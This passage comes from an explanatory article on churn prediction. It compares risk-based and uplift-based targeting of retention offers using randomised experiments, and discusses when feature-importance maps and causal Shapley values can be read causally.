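| Content | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Forgot that they subscribe | 100 | 180 | −80 |

If a company could contact only 1,000 people and chose them by risk, it would contact the first group and keep 10 of them. The undecided group has less than half the risk, but the offer would keep 120 of them. A perfect map of the risk model would explain why the first group is likely to leave, but it would not show that the offer would persuade very few of them to stay.

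In the plan trial, the call raised attrition by 4.6 percentage points among customers whose spending had been falling and by 2.4 points among those whose spending had been rising. In the control group, which received no call, 6.3% of customers with falling spending left, compared with 6.6% of those with rising spending. These rates give little support to Ascarza and colleagues' interpretation that the call did more harm to customers who were already at high risk. Most of the association between falling spending and attrition in the full sample seems to come from the campaign.

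The researchers also looked for customers whom the operator could safely call. Among 2,565 customers with low overspending and stable bills, the phone group's attrition rate was 0.66 percentage points lower than the control group's. With a standard error of 1.55 points, this is no evidence that calling them helped, although the campaign did less damage among them than on average.

### Whether uplift models choose better than risk models

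In 2018, Eva Ascarza's "Retention Futility" compared choosing customers by their risk of leaving with choosing them by their estimated response to an offer. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility* describes two randomised experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used random forests to estimate each customer's response from past behaviour and other records. Choosing customers by estimated response instead of risk lowered attrition by 4.1 to 8.7 points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave raised attrition.

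Neither company ran the two rules against each other. As Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*, the comparison was a simulation based on the experiments' data. Such a simulation is possible because chance decided who received the offer. For any rule, some customers happened to get the treatment that the rule would have given them, and their outcomes can stand in for everyone's. If T is 1 for customers who received the offer, p is the probability of receiving it, π is 1 for customers whom the rule would target, and Y is 1 for those who stayed, the estimated share who would stay under the rule is the average of

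π · T · Y / p + (1 − π) · (1 − T) · Y / (1 − p).

Dividing by p or 1 − p makes up for the customers who got the other treatment. The method is sound, but the estimate can be noisy.

The noise matters in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025), which analyses a randomised test of retention messages at a subscription shopping service. The service's old rule messaged customers whose predicted chance of staying was below 0.391, about 35% of all customers. A rule based on an uplift model chose only 6.5%. By the formula above, 95.8% of customers would stay under the uplift rule and 92.4% under the old one. But the weights in the formula should average 1, and by chance they averaged about 1.03 for the uplift rule. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects for this and gives 93.4% for the uplift rule and 93.0% for the old one. Sapru reports no margin of error for these figures, so the uplift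 rule may not have kept any more customers, although it would have sent far fewer messages.

*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes what appears to be the same experiment and gives a reason to send fewer messages. Customers with scores above 0.6 hardly responded to them, and those with low scores tended to respond badly. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) reports an older case that also supports contacting fewer customers. A mobile operator with an annual attrition rate of 9% sent a retention offer to all its customers, and the rate rose to 10%. When it sent the offer to only 30% of them, chosen with an uplift model, the rate fell to 7.8%.

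There is also good evidence that contacting high-risk customers can reduce attrition. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes a randomised trial in which a telecommunications firm phoned customers whom its model had flagged as likely to leave. The calls reduced their attrition by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%, and by a further 1.3 points when the firm also planned to call their friends. The trial does not show whether an uplift model would have chosen better people to call.

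Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, compared several rules for choosing which students to remind about renewing their financial aid. They used an experiment on more than 53,000 students, in which the City University of New York sent reminders by text and email to a random subset. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Reminding a random half of the students would achieve half of that gain. A causal forest, which adapts random forests to estimate effects instead of outcomes, chose a half that would achieve 68% of it. Targeting the students least likely to apply did very poorly, while targeting those most likely to apply did well.

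The best rule started with students whose chance of applying was near the middle, and it achieved about 75% of the gain. It was based on the assumption that a reminder raises everyone's logit by the same amount. If that amount is 0.3, the reminder raises a 50% chance of applying to 57%, but a 5% chance only to 6.6% and a 95% chance only to 96.2%. This rule beat the more flexible causal forest because a student's chance of applying is much easier to estimate than the effect of a reminder on that chance (the uplift). The university never observes the same student both with and without a reminder, so uplift has to be estimated from noisy differences between groups.

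Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, found that this difficulty often cancels the advantage of uplift models. They reanalysed five randomised trials, on cash grants, job training, class sizes, acupuncture and a remedy for sore throats. The class-size trial was the only one in which choosing people by estimated effect was clearly better than choosing them by risk. In the other four, the data did not show which rule was better. People at higher risk also tended to benefit somewhat more in most of the trials, though the estimates were very uncertain.

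Sharma and Wilder then ranked people using their actual outcomes, to imitate a much better model, and choosing people by effect did best in all five trials. They conclude that better data would bring substantial gains. That may be true, but the size of the gains is doubtful because the ranking used the same outcomes as the evaluation. People who did well by luck would rank higher, and their luck would then count as a benefit of the treatment.

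A retention team that has run a large randomised campaign therefore has reason to try an uplift model and to check it against a simple rule based on risk. The results apply to the campaign that produced them. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analyse many experiments together to separate the part of an effect that depends on the customer from the parts that depend on the campaign's design and timing.

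Heat maps of uplift models need as much care as those of risk models. Age, grades and course credits were among the most important features in Athey and colleagues' causal forest, so the effect of a reminder varied with them. The researchers point out that the importance scores don't show in which direction or by how much. The scores also don't mean that raising a student's grades would make the student apply for aid.

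### When a map can have a causal reading

Under some conditions, a model's dependence on a feature does match the feature's effect. The statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie set out such conditions in "Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models". They start from partial dependence, which is the model's average prediction when the analyst sets one feature to the value s for everyone and leaves the other columns, c, as they are:

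PD(s) = (1/n) Σ_i f(s, c_i).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment uses this same calculation to obtain a causal effect. The result matches the causal effect if the model predicts accurately, the other columns account for all the confounding, and none of them is a consequence of the feature. For the invented bug data, a model with columns for bugs and usage predicts that 30% of users would leave if everyone met a bug and 25% if nobody did. The difference of 5 percentage points is the true effect.

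The conditions apply to one feature at a time. The same model may misstate the effect of usage on attrition, because it has no column for need, which affects both. In *The challenges and dangers of causally interpreting machine learning models*, Greenwell and Schappler recommend deciding which columns to include by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They concede that analysts often cannot verify the diagram.

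These conditions are especially hard to meet with an activity log, because almost anything that happens early in the log can affect what the user does later, and the later days are also inputs to the model. If a bug in week 1 makes someone listen less in weeks 2 to 4, a model that uses all four weeks already includes that drop in listening among its inputs. At best, the map can then show only the part of the bug's effect on attrition that does not pass through later listening. To estimate the whole effect, the analyst needs a separate model whose log ends when the bug occurs. A single map of a sequence model therefore cannot show the whole causal effect of every cell.

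Causal Shapley values, which Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, try to include such indirect effects. Ordinary SHAP asks how the prediction changes when some inputs become known. The causal version asks how it changes when someone sets those inputs to the user's values and lets the consequences follow:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The word "do" marks an intervention. Setting a feature changes the things it causes but leaves its own causes alone.

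The scores depend on causal relationships that the analyst has to supply. For example, the invented model from earlier uses only minutes of listening, with z = −0.01 × minutes. One subscriber met a bug and listened for 50 minutes, and the baseline is a subscriber who met no bug and listened for 100. Their logits differ by 0.5, and the scores below divide that difference between the features.

| Method and assumption | Score for the bug | Score for listening |
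|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP with independent inputs | 0 | +0.5 |
| Causal version, if the bug cut listening by 50 minutes | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Causal version, if an old phone caused both the bug and the low listening | 0 | +0.5 |

All three rows use the same data and model. The last two differ only in what the analyst believes about bugs and phones, so causal Shapley values cannot be evidence for that belief.

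Even when the belief is right, the score also doesn't measure the effect of fixing the bug. In the second row, preventing the bug would have lowered the logit by 0.5, twice the bug's score, because Shapley values split that effect between the bug and the drop in listening it caused. The scores explain the model's predictions, not actual attrition. In Dillon and colleagues' simulation, a model trained without the variable for need would wrongly predict that discounts drive customers away, and causal Shapley values would reproduce that error.

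### Maps as a source of hypotheses

A heat map can help a retention team even if it doesn't show what causes attrition, as long as the team treats a bright cell as a suggestion for an experiment. Greenwell and Schappler describe a consulting project on metal ingots, worth $30,000 each, that kept cracking during production. The historical data had more than 90 variables. The consultants trained a simple model and picked out the variables that seemed most important, which left them far fewer to test. They then ran a small randomised trial on those variables, which confirmed the cause.

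This one success is encouraging, but nobody has counted the projects in which the important variables did not lead to an improvement. A company can also rarely set a user's behaviour the way a factory sets a furnace's temperature. The attrition studies that made heat maps did not test whether changing a highlighted feature changed attrition, so there is no direct evidence that bright cells lead to successful experiments more often than an experienced manager's guesses. A company could find out by testing several actions, some based on bright cells and others proposed by staff who had not seen the map, and comparing how many of each reduced attrition.

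For the invented bug data, the company could release a fix to a random half of its users first. The trial should include users at every level of predicted risk so that the company can also see which users benefit. It should measure how many users leave in each half. The model's score could mislead, because a model that associates bugs with staying would predict higher attrition after the fix.

The trial would need about 4,900 users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attrition from 27.5% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about four times as many to detect a difference of the same size between the effects on heavy and light users.
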